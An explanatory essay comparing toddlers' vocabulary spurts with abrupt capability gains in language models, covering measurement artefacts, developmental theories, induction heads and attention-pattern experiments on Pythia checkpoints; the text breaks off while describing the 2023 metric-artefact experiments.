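# Vocabulary spurts in children and abrupt capability gains in AI: which explanations transfer, and what they mean for forecasting

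## What is being compared, and how each is measured

A vocabulary spurt is a marked rise in the rate at which a child adds new words. Psychologists usually place it in the second year of life, and they have argued for decades over whether it is a distinct stage or part of a gradual improvement. A similar argument began in machine learning around 2022, when researchers collected cases of abilities that smaller language models (programs that learn to predict text) lacked and that seemed to appear suddenly in larger ones. Almost everyone in both fields accepts that the curves rise, but people disagree about whether the cause is a real change in the learner, the scoring method, or many gradual processes running together. The answer has practical consequences for AI. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a model that suddenly became able to find and exploit critical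 software flaws would be harder to handle than one that improved predictably.

### The usual course of early vocabulary

Children say their first words between 8 and 14 months of age and reach an average of about 300 words by 24 months (Ganger and Brent, 2004, *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt*). Growth is slow at first. The average child has just over 30 words by 15 months, or about ten new words a month, according to *Vocabulary Growth*, a teaching module from I-LABS at the University of Washington.

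Vocabulary growth has to speed up at some point. Frank (2024) estimates in *Word Learning* that literate adults know 30,000 to 60,000 words, and anyone who reaches 60,000 by age 18 has averaged nearly ten new words a day since their first birthday. The traditional claim about the spurt is more specific. It holds that children learn slowly until they can say about 50 words, typically near 18 months, and then switch to a separate stage of much faster learning. Some researchers call this the vocabulary burst or the naming explosion.

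Estimates of the two speeds vary. Samuelson and McMurray, in *What does it take to learn a word?*, say that children add one or two words a week at first. A popular textbook that Ganger and Brent quote gives one to three words a month before the spurt and 10 to 20 a week after it. At one to three words a month, a child would not reach 30 words by 15 months, so that rate can't be right for an average child. It also makes the change in speed look larger.

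Children also vary very widely around the average. *Modelling Vocabulary Growth from Birth to Young Adulthood* (Moore and ten Bosch, 2009) uses checklist data on 1,789 American children to estimate that half of children say about 300 words at two years, while fast learners reach that number at around 19 months and slow learners at around 30. The paper's "fast learner" is a rough construct (the set of words that at least 20% of children said at a given age), but a gap of nearly a year between ordinary children is typical of this field.

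All of these numbers count words that children say, but children understand words before they say them. In *Early lexical development*, Benedict (1979) followed eight infants who understood 50 words at about 13 months and said 50 at about 18 months. They learned to understand new words twice as fast as they learned to say them. In the encyclopedia entry, Frank gives two reasons for this gap. Speech is physically difficult to produce, and a listener can manage with only part of a word's meaning. For example, a child may know that "gazelle" names an animal without knowing which one. So a sudden rise in words said could in principle come from better control of the mouth, without anything unusual in how children learn meanings.

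### Diaries and checklists

Most of the evidence on early vocabulary comes from parents, who record it in one of two ways.

The older way to measure children's vocabulary growth is a diary. Ganger and Brent asked parents of twins to write down every day all the different words each twin used. Parents marked immediate imitations, which did not count, and posted the lists to the laboratory each week. The researchers contacted them every three or four weeks to sort out problems. A good diary can include any word and dates each new one almost to the day. But keeping one is a lot of work, and if a parent stops writing for two weeks and then resumes, the backlog looks like a burst of learning. Ganger and Brent therefore dropped any child with more than ten consecutive missing days. This and their other criteria left 20 children from 98 pairs of twins for the main analysis.

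The newer and now far more common method is a checklist, the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory (CDI). The full forms list 396 words for infants and 680 for toddlers (Fenson and colleagues, *MacArthur CDI short forms*). Parents of younger children mark each word the child "understands" or "understands and says", while parents of older children mark only the words the child says. A word counts as "understands and says" if the child knows what it means and says it without prompting (Marchman, Dale and Fenson, 2023, *MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories*). Parents report what the child does now, and they recognise words on a list instead of recalling them. *Consistency and Variability in Children's Word Learning Across Languages* (Braginsky, Yurovsky and colleagues, 2019) describes both features as deliberate protections against bias.

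The checklist measures total vocabulary reasonably well. Repeat administrations correlate at 0.80 to 0.90, and scores correlate at 0.72 with a laboratory measure of spoken vocabulary. However, Frank, Braginsky and colleagues (2016), who introduced the main public archive of CDI data in *Wordbank*, warn that some parents overestimate their child's vocabulary and others underestimate it. They add that the checklist's designers never meant a single tick to prove that a particular child knows a particular word. Scores also have to level off as a child's vocabulary approaches the list's limit of 680 words, however fast the child is still learning, so the checklist itself causes the flattening at the top of many published curves.

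Researchers often use checklists to calculate each word's age of acquisition, a population measure defined as the age at which half of children know the word. Many of the large data sets include each child only once, so a curve drawn through different children at 16, 17 and 18 months can't show whether any one child's vocabulary jumped.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. Training runs text through the function, compares its prediction with the word that actually came next, and shifts all the parameters slightly to make that word a more likely prediction. This repeats for billions or trillions of words. As CSET puts it, nobody enters facts such as "apples grow on trees", though trained models do learn them.

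The loss is the average error of these predictions over a large body of text. The error on each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word, so a probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss combines errors on grammar, geography and arithmetic into one number. It falls smoothly and predictably as models grow, which is a large part of why jumps on particular tasks attracted attention.

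A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many benchmarks use threshold measures, which give credit only for completely correct answers.

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and testing them in order gives something like a growth record. Training also depends on chance, through the random starting values and the order of the texts. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so two runs can be identical in everything but the seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) publicly released 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

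Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or the training compute, which researchers count in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). The three usually rise together, but not always. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, but used similar compute.

Language models learn from far more words than children do. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, puts the most a child hears by age three at roughly 30 to 40 million words, while developers routinely train models on trillions. The order of the input also differs. Fyshe (2025), in *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, compares standard training to sitting a baby in front of a browser that pulls up random web pages all day.

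### The 2022 definition of an emergent ability

The AI side of the debate goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and concludes that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

One of their examples was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10²² FLOPs). Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern, with the jump at 68 billion parameters (about 10²³ FLOPs). Current models do such sums easily, but the example is still cited because of the shape of the curve.

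Because the compute axis is logarithmic, a step that looks vertical may cover a large increase in compute. GPT-3's versions with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters differ more than tenfold in compute, and there was no GPT-3 model in between to test. Wei and colleagues also said that the threshold is not a fixed property of the ability, since better training data could lower it.

CSET noticed that the definition leaves out both suddenness and unpredictability, although the surrounding text makes clear that the researchers meant both. Read literally, it would cover an ability that grew gradually. It is still the standard wording, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it alongside the objection that the jumps come from the choice of score. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists studies that use the word differently, calling an ability emergent just because nobody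 explicitly trained the model for it. Such an ability may develop slowly, so it has no bearing on whether jumps are real.

### Three horizontal axes

Graphs of sudden improvement put three different quantities along the bottom, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

One axis is experience within a single learner. For a child, this might be age, words heard so far, or words already known. For a model, it is the amount of training so far, measured at successive checkpoints. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses this axis, dating an ability to the earliest training step at which the correct next word is the model's top prediction.

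Another is model size, which Wei and colleagues plotted across separately trained models. Each point on their graphs is a different model that started training from random numbers, so the graphs don't show how any single model changed during training. A large model that can add may have learned addition gradually or abruptly, and the graph would look the same either way.

The third axis is calendar date. Each point represents the models companies had released by then, and a newer model may differ from an older one in size, data, training method and the prompting tricks users have discovered. Forecasting contests typically use this axis. CSET describes a series run by Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated some benchmark scores for 2022, then did much better the following year. An error like that could come from misjudging how abilities depend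 on scale, how much companies would spend, or both.

A child's growth curve tracks only a single learner's experience, so a toddler's 50th word is not the same sort of point as a 13-billion-parameter model on a curve plotted by model size, however alike the curves look. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for shifting the study of emergence from model size to the training process, which would bring the two fields closer together.

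Even then the match is imperfect. Children hear mostly new sentences, whereas small research models often train on the same text many times. Frank's models went through 24 million words of speech to children 20 times. To get closer to a child's situation, Frank also trained a series of separate models on between half a million words of that text and the full 24 million, as stand-ins for one learner at successive ages.

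### Totals, rates and changes in rate

The vertical axis is just as problematic. The figures below are the median numbers of words children said in a CDI study quoted in ParentData's *More on the CDC Developmental Milestones*. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction and division.

| Age | Running total | Rate since the previous row | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 55 words | – | – |
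| 23 months | 225 words | about 24 words a month | – |
| 30 months | 569 words | about 49 words a month | up by about 25 words a month |

The running total grows tenfold in 14 months, which looks like a take-off when plotted on its own. The rate doubles, which is a real speed-up (and 569 was probably an underestimate, according to the study). These data can't show whether there was also a *stage change*, meaning a slow period and a fast period with the rate changing more quickly between them than within either. In that case the last column would rise and then fall back. Seeing this takes at least three entries in that column, and so at least five totals, but here there is only one entry.

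The running total can be misleading. Suppose a child says four new words in her first month of talking, eight in her second, twelve in her third, and always four more than the month before. After a year she has 312 words, close to the real average at 24 months if she started on her first birthday. She took more than four months to reach 50 words, then added 48 in the twelfth month. Her parents would probably report an explosion, even though her rate rose by the same amount each month, without a sudden change in any month.

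For this reason, when Ganger and Brent tested individual children, they looked for an inflection point in the rate of word learning, where the rate climbs faster than it does before or after. A steepening curve of benchmark scores is likewise weak evidence of a break.

### Four explanations

These curves have four proposed explanations, each with a version for children and a version for neural networks. The explanations are compatible, and more than one might well apply to the same learner.

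- The learner itself changes, as when a child is supposed to realise that things have names, and from then on it learns or works in a new way.
- The skill grows smoothly, and a measure that counts only full success turns the smooth growth into a jump.
- The learner works on many items in parallel, few of them easy and most of them harder, so steady progress on all of them completes a handful early and a great many later on.
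- Words or skills already learned help with new ones, so learning feeds on itself and speeds up.

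## The view that a sudden rise marks a change in how the learner works

The most direct explanation of a sudden rise is that something in the learner has changed. Psychologists have proposed that toddlers suddenly grasp what names are for, start sorting objects into categories, work out where words begin and end, or get better at recalling words. In neural networks, researchers have found small internal mechanisms that form over a short period of training, just as an ability appears.

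Children's language changes in several ways besides vocabulary growth late in the second year, which is part of the case that the spurt marks a change in how they learn. Dapretto and Bjork (2000), in *The Development of Word Retrieval Abilities in the Second Year*, point out that children usually start combining words soon after the spurt begins. They also talk more about things that are out of sight and stop using many of their idiosyncratic early words. A single underlying change would explain why these changes happen at about the same time.

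Brain recordings also provide some evidence for this view. Dapretto and Bjork cite a study in which Mills, Coffey and Neville played words to children aged 13 to 20 months. In the younger children, the responses that distinguished familiar words from unfamiliar ones covered wide areas of both hemispheres. By 20 months, they occurred only in parts of the left hemisphere. But as Dapretto and Bjork warn, learning language may itself reorganise the brain, so the recordings don't show whether the change in the brain caused the gain in language or resulted from it.

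### Learning what names are for

The best-known proposal is the naming insight, a realisation that words refer to things, or that everything has a name. Dore (1978), McShane (1980) and Kamhi (1986) each put forward a version of it. As Ganger and Brent summarise the idea, a child's earliest words are sounds tied to particular routines, so a child might say "bye-bye" only while waving at the door. After the insight, the child uses words to refer and starts to learn them quickly. This would explain the shape of the curve well, because insights tend to come at a particular moment and this one would help with every name the child met afterwards.

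The main difficulty is that children understand many words before the insight is supposed to happen. In Dapretto and Bjork's study, the nine children at the earliest stage said 42 words on average but understood 189, according to their parents. It is hard to see how they had learned so many if they hadn't yet realised that words refer to things. Dapretto and Bjork also cite experiments by Woodward, Markman and Fitzsimmons (1994) in which children learned new words from brief exposure well before the usual age of the spurt.

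Later work has found a connection between names and objects even earlier. LaTourrette, Chan and Waxman (2023), in *A principled link between object naming and representation is available to infants*, found that at both 7 and 12 months, infants' memory for the same objects depended on how they had heard them named. One shared name leads infants to encode what the objects have in common, while separate names lead them to encode the differences. *The precision of 12-month-old infants' link between language and categorization* reports that, in a sample of 24, infants already varied in how precise this link was, and that its precision predicted their vocabulary size both then and six months later.

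A defender of the naming insight could reply that a seven-month-old who is sensitive to names may still be far from knowing that everything has one. An experiment described in *Words, kinds and causal powers* (Gopnik and Nazzi, 2003) gives this reply some support. The experimenter showed children three objects that looked completely different and gave two of them the same name, then held up one of that pair and asked for "the one that goes with this one". Children of 20 months tended to choose the object with the matching name, but children of 16 months did not. Both ages did equally well when the objects had no names and two of them looked alike.

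So children seem to gain a new way of using names at around the age when the vocabulary spurt happens. However, the experiment compared different children at two ages four months apart, so the ability could have grown gradually in between. Among the 20-month-olds, those with larger vocabularies did better, which could mean that the ability helps children learn words or that knowing more words produces the ability.

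### Sorting objects into categories

Gopnik and Meltzoff (1987) linked the spurt to a change in how children sort things. In studies of this kind, a child plays freely with a mixed group of objects, such as four identical yellow rectangles and four identical clear pill-boxes. Younger children may gather up all the boxes, but perhaps only because they like boxes. At about 18 months, children begin to put all the rectangles in one place and all the boxes in another. Gopnik and Meltzoff later found the same behaviour with four different rings and four different pencils. They argued that these children had come to expect every object to belong to some category, which would give them a reason to want a name for each one.

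The evidence here is better than for the naming insight. Gopnik and Meltzoff followed children over time and found that the children began this exhaustive sorting about a week before their naming spurt. Gopnik and Nazzi report that the relationship remained strong when the researchers held age constant, which suggests that the timing isn't just a coincidence of many things happening at around 18 months. The spurt had no similar relationship with two other abilities that develop at about that age: understanding that hidden objects still exist, and using one thing to get another. Mervis and Bertrand replicated the link between sorting and naming in both typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome.

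Ganger and Brent list three papers that dispute the correlation: Gershkoff-Stowe and colleagues (1997), Schafer and Plunkett (1998), and Woodward, Markman and Fitzsimmons. Mervis and Bertrand themselves did not find it in children with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, so at least some children seem to build a vocabulary in another way.

The way Gopnik and Meltzoff dated the spurt is also a problem. They placed it at the point where a child learned at least ten new object words in three weeks. Every child eventually reaches that speed, whether suddenly or gradually. Their result therefore connects sorting with reaching that speed, but does not show whether the speed changed abruptly.

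Learning words may also lead children to sort. Korean speakers often omit nouns, and Gopnik and her colleagues found that Korean-speaking mothers used fewer nouns with their children than English-speaking mothers did. The Korean-speaking children started exhaustive sorting later, although they were ahead of the English speakers in means-ends understanding. Gopnik and Nazzi conclude that hearing many names probably encourages children to sort, and that learning words and forming categories may help each other. This is plausible, but it makes sorting a poor candidate for the change that sets off the spurt, because if each helps the other, vocabulary growth could speed up without any sudden change in the child.

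### Finding word boundaries

Speech has no reliable gaps between words, so a child has to work out where each word starts and ends. Plunkett (1993), in *Lexical segmentation and vocabulary growth in early language acquisition*, suggested that learning to do this might trigger the vocabulary spurt. A child who has learned "what's that" as a single unit can use it in only one way. Once the child separates the words, they can use each one in other ways, and new words become easier to pick out.

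Plunkett followed two Danish children between their first and second birthdays. He used the precision and fluency of their pronunciation to judge whether a stretch of speech was a fragment, a word or a memorised phrase. In both children, vocabulary growth was consistent with segmentation triggering the spurt. But two children can't establish a general pattern, and the researcher's decision about what counts as a word affects both the vocabulary curve and the record of segmentation.

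The gap between understanding and speech is also a problem for the segmentation explanation, because a child who understands nearly 200 words must already have picked most of them out of what people say. The narrower claim that segmentation holds back speech could still be true if children run words together when they talk, even though they can separate them by ear.

### Calling words to mind

Dapretto and Bjork's own proposal, that toddlers get better at retrieving words late in the second year, avoids this objection. A child who hears "duck" has to recall the animal, but to say "duck" the child has to retrieve the sound of the word with nothing to prompt it. Adults experience the difference when a word is on the tip of their tongue, since they would recognise it instantly if someone else said it. Better retrieval could let toddlers start saying many words they already understood.

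Dapretto and Bjork tested 30 children aged 14 to 24 months. They had no record of how fast each child's vocabulary was growing, so they used the ratio of words understood to words said to estimate whether the child had gone through a spurt. They classed children with a ratio of at least 3 to 1 as "before the spurt" and children with a ratio of 1.5 to 1 or less as "after."

An experimenter showed each child four flat puzzle pieces, such as a cat or an apple, and hid two in each of two boxes. According to the parents, the child could already name all four. The experimenter asked what was in each box and later asked the child to find each object ("Where's the cat?"). Both tasks require remembering what is hidden where, but only the first requires coming up with the name. Afterwards the child looked through a book of 44 photographs with their mother, and the researchers counted naming errors,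 meaning wrong names for things the child had previously named correctly.

| Group | Words said | Words understood | Hidden objects named | Pictures named in the book | Naming errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spurt (9 children) | 42 | 189 | 25% | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| During the spurt (12 children) | 127 | 246 | 48% | 24.7 | 3.8 |
| After the spurt (9 children) | 269 | 304 | 72% | 32.1 | 1.8 |

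The groups differed clearly in how many hidden objects they named, but not reliably in how many they could find. One box had small photographs on its side, two of the hidden objects and two of other things. Across all the children, naming rose from 37% without pictures to 59% with them. The improvement was statistically reliable only in the "before" group, but a test comparing the groups' improvements found no difference.

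Children in the middle group made about 15 errors for every 100 pictures they named, against roughly 8 in the earliest group and 6 in the latest. Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith (1997) had found a similar rise and fall. Dapretto and Bjork think that children who can suddenly retrieve many more words have trouble keeping them apart, so a word they have just said interferes with the next, and that this interference fades with practice. A steady improvement in retrieval would not by itself produce a temporary increase in errors.

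This is good evidence that retrieval matters, but much weaker evidence that it changes suddenly. The share of hidden objects named rose by almost the same amount from each group to the next, and each child took the test only once. The grouping is also partly circular, because a child who struggles to retrieve words will say few of the words they understand and so will tend to land in the "before" group. The ratio used for grouping correlated with success at finding the objects (−0.48) at least as strongly as with success at naming them (−0.40), which doesn't fit well with a problem specific to naming.

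Dapretto and Bjork also accept that better retrieval may result from a growing vocabulary. They mention a 1992 neural network by Plunkett and colleagues in which small, continuous changes in connection strengths produced something like a vocabulary spurt.

All four proposals depend heavily on timing and assume there is a jump to explain, which Ganger and Brent found in only a minority of children. Samuelson and McMurray prefer to explain word learning, including the spurt, by simple, general processes working together. Researchers who study neural networks can look inside the learner while the change happens, which none of these psychologists could do.

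### How a mechanism can form quickly in a network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer contains many components called attention heads. As the model processes each token, each head draws information from the earlier tokens according to a set of weights, called its attention pattern. Early in training these weights are often nearly equal, so the head blends information from all the earlier tokens. A useful head is more selective, giving some tokens more weight than others.

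Induction heads are the classic example of selective heads that form quickly. They let a model continue a sequence that it has already seen in the same text. Suppose a passage contains the word "attention", split into the tokens "atten" and "tion", and "atten" then appears a second time. The mechanism has three steps:

1. A head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token just before it. The first "tion" now carries the information that it followed "atten".
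2. When "atten" comes up again, a head in a later layer matches it against these records and gives most of its weight to the earlier "tion".
3. The later head passes "tion" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The later head needs the earlier head's records to find a match, and those records don't help with this task until the later head can use them. Changes to either head therefore bring little reward in training until both are partly in place. After that, each improvement in one makes the other more useful, which is one way a long period without progress can end quickly.

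*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, recounts what Olsson and colleagues found about this process in 2022. Induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. To see what the heads did for the model, Olsson and colleagues measured how much better it predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, which shows how much it gains from the extra context. This gain grew sharply over the same period, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

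Olsson and colleagues also changed the design so that the model could use information about the previous token without a separate head to supply it. If the lack of that head was holding the ability back, this change should have made induction easier to learn, and it did. Models with more than one layer made the transition earlier, and single-layer models learned to use context in a way they otherwise never did.

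Chen and colleagues reported a similar case in models that learn by filling in missing words. Some attention heads came to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This syntactic attention appeared during a sharp drop in the loss, and scores on a grammar test improved afterwards. Suppressing syntactic attention delayed the grammatical ability.

Even so, a model's capabilities can change sharply without a sharp change in any one part. Barez and colleagues describe work by Singh and colleagues (2024) on small, controlled models, in which many heads gradually began to behave like induction heads. The heads' contributions were mostly additive, but their total rose abruptly.

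### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

The most direct evidence for a change inside the learner comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani and colleagues, New York University, June 2026). The study used Pythia, a public family of language models, trained from ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

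The researchers tested four simple abilities:

- copying the last item of a repeated string of numbers
- completing a word that appeared earlier in the text
- continuing a numbered list
- choosing the right name in a sentence where John gives something to Mary

For each ability, they gave the model one example and looked for the first checkpoint that got it right. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to copy the string, but some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average. Runs of the same size learned at very different times, in line with earlier results by Zhao and colleagues on how much depends on the seed.

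Baherwani and colleagues then measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute many emergent abilities to pass-or-fail scoring, but that can't explain a jump in this probability, which can take any value between 0 and 1. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), the team's plain-language account of the work, describes one model with 410 million parameters whose probability of copying correctly stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 within a very short interval.

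To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that could do the task with the one saved just before it. They gave both the same text and recorded the attention pattern of each head in the later checkpoint. Then they reran the earlier checkpoint with one head forced to use its later pattern. They left everything else unchanged, including the information the head passed on and all the processing that followed. They repeated this for every head, picked the 16 that raised the probability of the right answer most, and transferred those patterns together.

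The earlier checkpoint could now do the task with a probability close to that of the later one. For copying, the two most important patterns were easy to interpret. One head attended to the previous token and another to the item to be copied. Transferring just these two patterns recovered most of the improvement. Transferring more heads generally had a larger effect, so the ability depended on several heads together.

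### Why the change is abrupt

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built artificial tasks that have one. In one task, a model sees 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and has to predict 16 more. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits. It is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model has to learn which three input bits determine each output bit.

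This task gives no partial credit. A model that has found two of the three relevant bits can still only guess, because the third is random and reverses the answer half the time. The loss therefore stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the model learned the correct inputs for one output. In one drop that the researchers examined closely, two heads narrowed their attention to those inputs at the same moment. Runs with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times.

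The difficulty also varied as it would if the heads were searching for the right pattern. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8, and only one way to choose all 16. Tasks near the middle of this range were the hardest. With 8 relevant bits, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the correct pattern, it learned the task in under 1,000. Adding heads consistently improved learning in the artificial tasks. If each head is a separate chance of finding the pattern, that would also explain why larger models, which have more heads, usually learn earlier.

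### Why copying is stronger evidence than timing

When the researchers copied only the new attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint, it gave the right answer, so the patterns must have been what it lacked. Timing alone couldn't have shown this, because training may adjust every parameter a thousand times between neighbouring checkpoints, and many things change just as the ability appears. If the patterns had been only a side effect of some deeper change, copying them would have done nothing.

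The result also shows that the earlier checkpoint already had everything else it needed for the task, and failed because its heads were taking information from the wrong tokens. So the jump came from a real but small and local change inside the model.

Nobody can do the same with a toddler. A researcher would have to take one thing a child gained between 18 and 19 months and put it into the same child at 18 months, changing nothing else. There is no saved copy of the younger child, and no known way to transfer a single piece of learning into a brain. Dapretto and Bjork's picture cues are perhaps the nearest substitute, since they gave children some of the help with retrieval that they seemed to lack, and naming improved at once. But the cues helped with only a few words for a few minutes, so they couldn't show that better retrieval makes a child's vocabulary grow faster.

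### Limits of the Pythia result

The Pythia models in the study are very small. GPT-3 was more than 400 times the size of the largest one, and current models can do far harder tasks than copying strings. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

Each jump was also measured on a single example. When the researchers tried other examples of the same task, the ability appeared at different times, so an average over many examples would rise less sharply. Only seven of the ten runs at 410 million parameters could copy every string tested. In those seven, the top 16 heads for one string and the top 16 for another had an average of six heads in common, compared with the one or two expected by chance. In one run they had ten in common, and in another only two. Copying different strings seems to rely partly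 on the same heads, but the model doesn't learn to copy them all at once.

Whether a rise looks abrupt also depends on how often the learner is tested. For most of training, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens. That is at least 50 times as many words as a child hears by the age of three. A change between two checkpoints looks instantaneous on the graph, even if it was gradual.

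Finally, the changes in these models aren't much like the ones that theories about children describe. The naming insight is supposed to speed up the learning of nearly every later word. The Pythia models gained the ability to complete one particular sequence, which is closer to a child learning to say one particular word. Induction heads are a better match because they help with repeated material of almost any kind. But they improve the model's use of the text it is given, which is different from learning faster as training goes on.

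## The view that the measurement makes the jump

The sceptical explanation is that the learner improved gradually and the measurement produced the jump. In both fields, critics point to cut-offs, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Psychologists said a child had entered a spurt once the rate of learning passed a fixed number, and AI researchers gave credit only for answers that were completely right.

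### Rate criteria for a spurt

Psychologists who wanted to link the spurt to some other change had to say when each child went through it. Some assumed that a child with well over 50 words, or older than 20 months, had already done so. Most instead set a minimum rate of word learning, and Ganger and Brent list the rates they found in the literature. Lifter and Bloom (1989) required at least 20 words in total and 12 new ones in a month, while Poulin-Dubois and colleagues (1995) required 15 new object words in a month. Goldfield and Reznick (1990) used 10 new words in two and a half weeks, and Mervis and Bertrand (1995) used 10 in two weeks.

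Take again the imaginary child who starts with four new words a month and adds four to that rate every month. She never passes from a slow stage to a fast one, yet she meets every criterion sooner or later. (For simplicity, the table treats all her words as names for objects.)

| Criterion | Equivalent rate | When she meets it | Her total at the end of that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifter and Bloom | 12 words a month | third month | 24 words |
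| Gopnik and Meltzoff (10 in three weeks) | about 14 a month | fourth month | 40 words |
| Poulin-Dubois and colleagues | 15 a month | fourth month | 40 words |
| Goldfield and Reznick | about 17 a month | fifth month | 60 words |
| Mervis and Bertrand | about 22 a month | sixth month | 84 words |

The date of her "spurt" depends entirely on the criterion one uses. By Goldfield and Reznick's, it falls in the month when her vocabulary passes 50 words, which is when textbooks say to expect it.

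Every child must eventually meet all five criteria in the table, because reaching an adult vocabulary takes several new words a day and the strictest criterion requires only ten in a fortnight. Most children meet them early, since the average child learns roughly one new word a day between 15 and 24 months, which is fast enough for all five. Ninio (1995) used a method that was certain to find a spurt, because it defined the spurt as whichever two-month period showed the biggest increase.

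### The dispute over late spurts

Goldfield and Reznick followed 18 children whose mothers kept diaries from the time the children were 14 months old and discussed the entries by phone every two and a half weeks. Thirteen of the children learned words markedly faster for a period of up to three months, and nearly three-quarters of the words they learned in that period were nouns. The other five learned a more even mix of words at a more gradual pace. Goldfield and Reznick concluded that the spurt occurs in children who concentrate on learning names for things, and that children who spread their efforts across more kinds of words may not have one.

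Mervis and Bertrand objected that the study had ended too soon, since the children without a spurt had reached only 86 words on average. They followed three children, aged 18 to 20 months at the start, who already said well over 50 words but hadn't yet had a spurt. All three later had one, beginning at an average of 112 words. At about the same time, the children began to sort objects exhaustively and to learn the names of new objects from brief exposure.

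Goldfield and Reznick (1996), in *Measuring the vocabulary spurt*, replied that the two studies had assessed vocabulary differently and that a child's vocabulary size is not a reliable sign of a spurt. They wanted further studies to use continuous records of each child's words and to control for the effects of giving children the same cognitive tests repeatedly.

Mervis and Bertrand were probably right that the five slower children would eventually have met the criterion, but only because all children do. Meeting it doesn't show that these children, or the 13 with early spurts, passed from a slow stage to a fast one. For this reason, Ganger and Brent gave up rate criteria and compared two curves for each child.

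### Elbows, gaps and a trip to the zoo

Some researchers looked for an elbow in a graph of the child's running total instead of applying the criteria. Dromi's 1987 graph of her daughter Keren's vocabulary is a well-known example. But the running total of any child who speeds up steadily seems to have an elbow, and its position depends on where the graph ends. The imaginary child's total reaches half its final height early in the fifth month if the graph covers six months, but in the ninth month if it covers a year. She seems to take off four months later on the longer graph, though nothing about her has changed. Paul Bloom (2000), whom Ganger and Brent quote, argued that anyone looking for a spurt should plot the rate at which an individual child learns words. He knew of no evidence that any child had ever passed that test.

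The backlog after a gap in a diary can meet the criterion for a spurt. A child who learns a steady four words a week never reaches ten in a fortnight, but if her parent misses two weeks and then catches up, the diary records 12 new words in a single week. Ganger and Brent also discarded the last two weeks of every diary, in case parents had become less careful as they prepared to leave the study.

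Other bursts are genuine but come from the child's surroundings. A trip to the zoo may supply a dozen animal names in one day and hardly any verbs. The child then meets Goldfield and Reznick's criterion without getting better at learning words. Ganger and Brent think this could be why so many researchers saw nouns as central to the spurt, since the things nouns name often appear together. But such outings can't fully explain what Goldfield and Reznick found, because a day out would not raise a child's rate of learning for up to three months.

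### The arithmetic of a ten-token answer

In AI, the cut-off usually applies to each answer. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model has the same chance of getting each token right. If its errors are independent, its chance of getting all ten right is the per-token chance raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
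|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 is a large improvement, but it adds only 11 percentage points to the strict score, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 55. A small test exaggerates the contrast. On 100 questions, a model with a 0.1% chance of full success on each will score zero about nine times in ten, so it will look as if it can't do the task at all.

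Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this arithmetic the core of their argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They start from the smooth fall in loss as models grow, which means the probability of the right token rises smoothly towards 1. A score that requires L correct tokens is that probability raised to the power L, so it stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

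Longer answers also need bigger models. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) works this out for the case where the loss falls in proportion to N to the power −α, with N as the model's size. It finds that an answer with k parts then needs a model k^(1/α) times as large as a one-part answer needs for the same success rate. If α is 0.5, a ten-part answer needs a model 100 times as large. The paper also proves that a jump in a score with a cut-off does not imply a jump in the underlying quantity, though such a jump is still possible.

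Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that misreads a sum may get most of the digits wrong at once. When errors cluster like this, fully correct answers are more common than the table implies, and the curve is less steep.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Arithmetic in GPT-3 was the standard example of an emergent ability at the time, so Schaeffer and colleagues tested it first. They gave four models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. When they counted only fully correct answers, performance on the longer answers jumped. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or changes needed to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under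 the strict scoring. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

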